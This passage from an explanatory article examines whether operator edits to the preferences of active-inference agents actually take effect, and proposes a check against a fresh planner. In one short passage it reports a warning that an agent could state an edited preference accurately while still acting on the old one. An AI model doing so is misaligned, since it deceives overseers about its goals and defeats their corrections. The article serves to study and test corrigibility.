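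Millidge and Buckley calculate M from B under a uniformly random policy, which they chose heuristically. They note that the default policy must give enough probability to every part of the environment.

Random movement also weakens the influence of distant goals. In a long corridor with a discount of 0.9 and equal chances of stepping either way, each extra step from a goal multiplies its influence by 0.63, so less than a ten-thousandth remains twenty steps away. On larger grids, Millidge and Buckley set the discount to 5 to keep these small differences from vanishing. This helped in practice, but M no longer represented expected visit counts.

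### Changing goals in a two-level agent

*Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (Rangarajan and Rao, 2026) adds a second level of planning to deal with distance. The program uses M to group states into regions, which are often the rooms of a maze. It then stores a route from each region to its neighbours, plans a sequence of regions, and plans individual moves only in the last region.

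In tests, the agent had to push a ball to a target in three simulated mazes. It learned each maze once and then received a series of new goals. For each goal, the program recalculated only C and a matching set of scores for the regions, which is almost exactly what an operator's edit would do.

| Maze | Approximate number of open states | Goals reached with two levels | Goals reached with one level |
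|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 220 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Medium | 416 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Large | 736 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The one-level agent had the right preferences in every case, but its values became too small over long distances to guide it. In a smaller grid with four rooms, both agents headed for each new goal immediately. An agent using Q-learning, a standard method that stores the value of each action, needed substantial retraining for each one.

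These are among the clearest results in favour of editable preferences. But the method learns M from exploration that doesn't depend on the goal, so no old preference had limited the data the way always turning left did at the fork.

The stored routes are a kind of habit. They remain useful when the goal moves, because the agent can take the same route from one room to the next whatever it wants in the second room. However, they don't adjust to new penalties. If the operator gives a low score to one square near a doorway, the stored route still crosses it, since the program doesn't recalculate routes after an edit. The score of a region is also the sum of the scores of its states, so if the operator adds 2 to one square and subtracts 2 from another in the same room, the room's total doesn't change and the agent has no new reason to visit or avoid the room.

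### Rewards inside a structured model

Some learned models have parts that people can read. *AXIOM* (2025) presents an agent, also called AXIOM, that learns simple video games from the screen in 10,000 steps, without neural networks. The agent divides each image into objects, sorts them into types, and learns a set of simple motions such as falling or bouncing. Its last component groups situations into clusters, each of which records roughly where an object is, what is near it, what the agent does, how the object moves next and what reward follows.

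AXIOM makes a new plan at every step by simulating 64 to 512 possible futures, which takes 252 to 534 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor. It has no policy network to hold old preferences, but it has no separate C either. Its goals are inside its world model, because the planner scores futures using the rewards that the model's clusters predict.

A person can still find the rewards in AXIOM's clusters. For a game called Impact, the researchers plotted the clusters by position and coloured them by expected reward. A penalty cluster appears at the bottom of the screen, where the player misses the ball. An operator could presumably change the reward in that cluster, and in any others that cover the same event, and the next plan would use the new values. But AXIOM keeps learning, so if the game still penalises a missed ball, the old reward will gradually return, just as learned preference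 counts can restore an old C.

The old rewards can also affect which distinctions the model keeps. Every 500 frames, the program evaluates possible cluster mergers by their effect on the predictions of reward and motion. Suppose red and green fruit fall the same way and earn the same reward. Their clusters may merge, and an operator who later wanted the agent to collect only red fruit would find one reward entry covering both. An agent trained under the new preference would have kept the clusters separate, so the edited agent would fail the retraining test.

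Halfway through training, the researchers changed the colours or shapes of objects in the games, but not the rewards. The agent coped with new shapes. New colours made it create new object types and relearn how they behaved, so its performance dipped and then recovered. When the researchers told it in advance that colours might change, it matched the objects to their old types by shape alone and avoided the dip. This shows that people can correct a labelled part of the model, though here the part was an object's identity, not a preference.

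Builders could make the rewards equally easy to correct by having the clusters predict events, such as "ball missed", and storing a score for each event in a separate C. New experience would then update the agent's predictions without changing its preferences.

### Preferences written as sentences

*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes replacing the numbers in A, B, C and D with text. A large language model would use the text to interpret observations, predict results and rank plans. One of the paper's sample preferences is "Maintain solution parsimony with 95% confidence while satisfying all test cases." Higher-level agents would pass preferences down to lower-level ones, with human values at the top.

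Wen argues that in complex environments, a numeric C is no easier to understand than the weights of a neural network. This challenges Albarracin and colleagues, who value such models because their parts have labels. Labels do help, since anyone can read C = (2, 0) when the two outcomes have names. But Çatal and colleagues' car uses four latent numbers as its goal, which supports Wen's view.

Wen reports no working agent or experiments for this proposal and describes the paper's predictions as hypothetical. Wen suggests adding new measures to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles. One would track how agents respond to human feedback during a task, which comes close to measuring whether an edit works. Another would track how far agents' preferences drift from the original constraints.

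Editing a sentence takes very little effort, but the language model also has tendencies from its training. Suppose that with no stated preference, the model gives the old action odds of 99 to 1 over the new one, or 4.6 nats, and that the operator's sentence shifts the log odds by 3 nats towards the new action. The old action still has a probability of 0.83. These tendencies act like a habit prior that the operator can't print or flatten. Wen suggests that more assertive wording could play the role of higher precision, so a firmer sentence might help. Experiments are needed to measure how large these tendencies are in practice.

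Old preferences could also survive elsewhere in Wen's design:

- The agent's conversation history may contain plans made for the old goal.
- A searchable store of past actions and their results can supply habits, because the agent reuses earlier solutions when a task looks familiar.
- Later training of the language model on the agent's experience could build those habits into its weights.
- When prediction errors persist, a high-level agent may create new agents with different preferences, which might not include the operator's edit.

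The agent's own account of its preferences wouldn't prove that it acts on them. Wen warns that language models may learn to give safe-sounding answers that don't match their behaviour. An agent could therefore state the new preference accurately and keep acting on the old one.

### How the designs compare

| Design | What the builders train | What an edit requires | Replanning test | Retraining test |
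|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | The encoder | A new C | Passes | Passes if C played no part in the training |
| Fresh planning | The world model | A new C | Passes | Passes if the model covers the new goal |
| Preferences as input | A policy network, under many preferences | A new C | Likely to pass for familiar preferences | Likely to pass for familiar preferences |
| Successor representation | M, or the B it comes from | A new C and perhaps a new M | Passes if M gives the new goal enough weight | Depends on what the agent explored |
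| AXIOM | The whole model, including rewards | New rewards in every relevant cluster | Should pass until learning restores the old rewards | May fail if clusters have merged |
| Preferences as text | The language model | A new sentence and perhaps a cleared memory | Depends on the model's training | Depends on the model's training |

The encoder-only design does best on both tests, but it works only where builders can describe the task with a manageable number of discrete states. Fresh planning is the next safest choice if the agent has time to plan.

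### A check for any design

The comparison with a fresh planner that can reveal goals stored outside C also works for these designs. Recording the agent's probabilities before the edit as well makes the results easier to interpret:

1. Choose the situations and record the agent's beliefs in each. Most should be ones where the old and new preferences favour different actions. A few should be ones where the edit ought to change nothing.
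2. Record the probability of each action before the edit.
3. Edit a copy of the agent and record the probabilities again.
4. Calculate the probabilities for the fresh planner, leaving out any trained policy network.

Several of the agents described so far show why all three sets of probabilities matter. The left/right agents use γ = 1.

| Agent | Action | Before | After | Fresh planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
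| Policy network that copied the old planner | Left | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Nine-to-one habit in E | Left | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Signpost agent with the small edit | Left | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Successor agent with the old M, at the fork | Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Successor agent with the old M, in the hall | Walk to the fork | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The copied policy does not reflect the edit, and the habit reflects part of it. The signpost agent matches the fresh planner, so its design is working and the operator just needs a larger score. The successor agent responds correctly at the fork. In the hall, its behaviour changes completely, when comparison with the fresh planner shows that it should have kept walking to the fork. An operator who compared only its behaviour before and after the edit might mistake this change for success.

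By checking probabilities, an operator can also detect partial changes, such as the one in the agent with the habit, that they could miss by watching actions. Some agents, including language models, may not report their probabilities. The operator then has to estimate them by running each situation repeatedly, and a hundred runs give an estimate to within about ten percentage points.

Fresh planning can be slow, but the operator needs it only for the test situations. At ten seconds each, a hundred situations take about 17 minutes. They should include places the agent rarely visits and decisions several steps before the new goal, since the fork and the seven-step planner both fail when the goal is far away.

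Comparing the edited agent with a fresh planner can't detect an error they share. If both use the same encoder, swapped labels will cause the same error in both, so the operator also needs test situations where a person knows the right answer. An agent that plans every decision afresh will always match a planner with the same horizon, so the comparison is useful only if the second planner plans further ahead.

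For an agent like Wen's, the closest thing to a fresh planner is a new copy with the edited sentence and an empty memory. Differences between the running agent's choices and the copy's would reveal old preferences in the conversation history or stored experiences. Both have the same weights, so a habit from the language model's training would affect them equally. To look for such a habit, the operator could run the same situations with no stated preference, then with the opposite preference, and see how much the agent's choices change.
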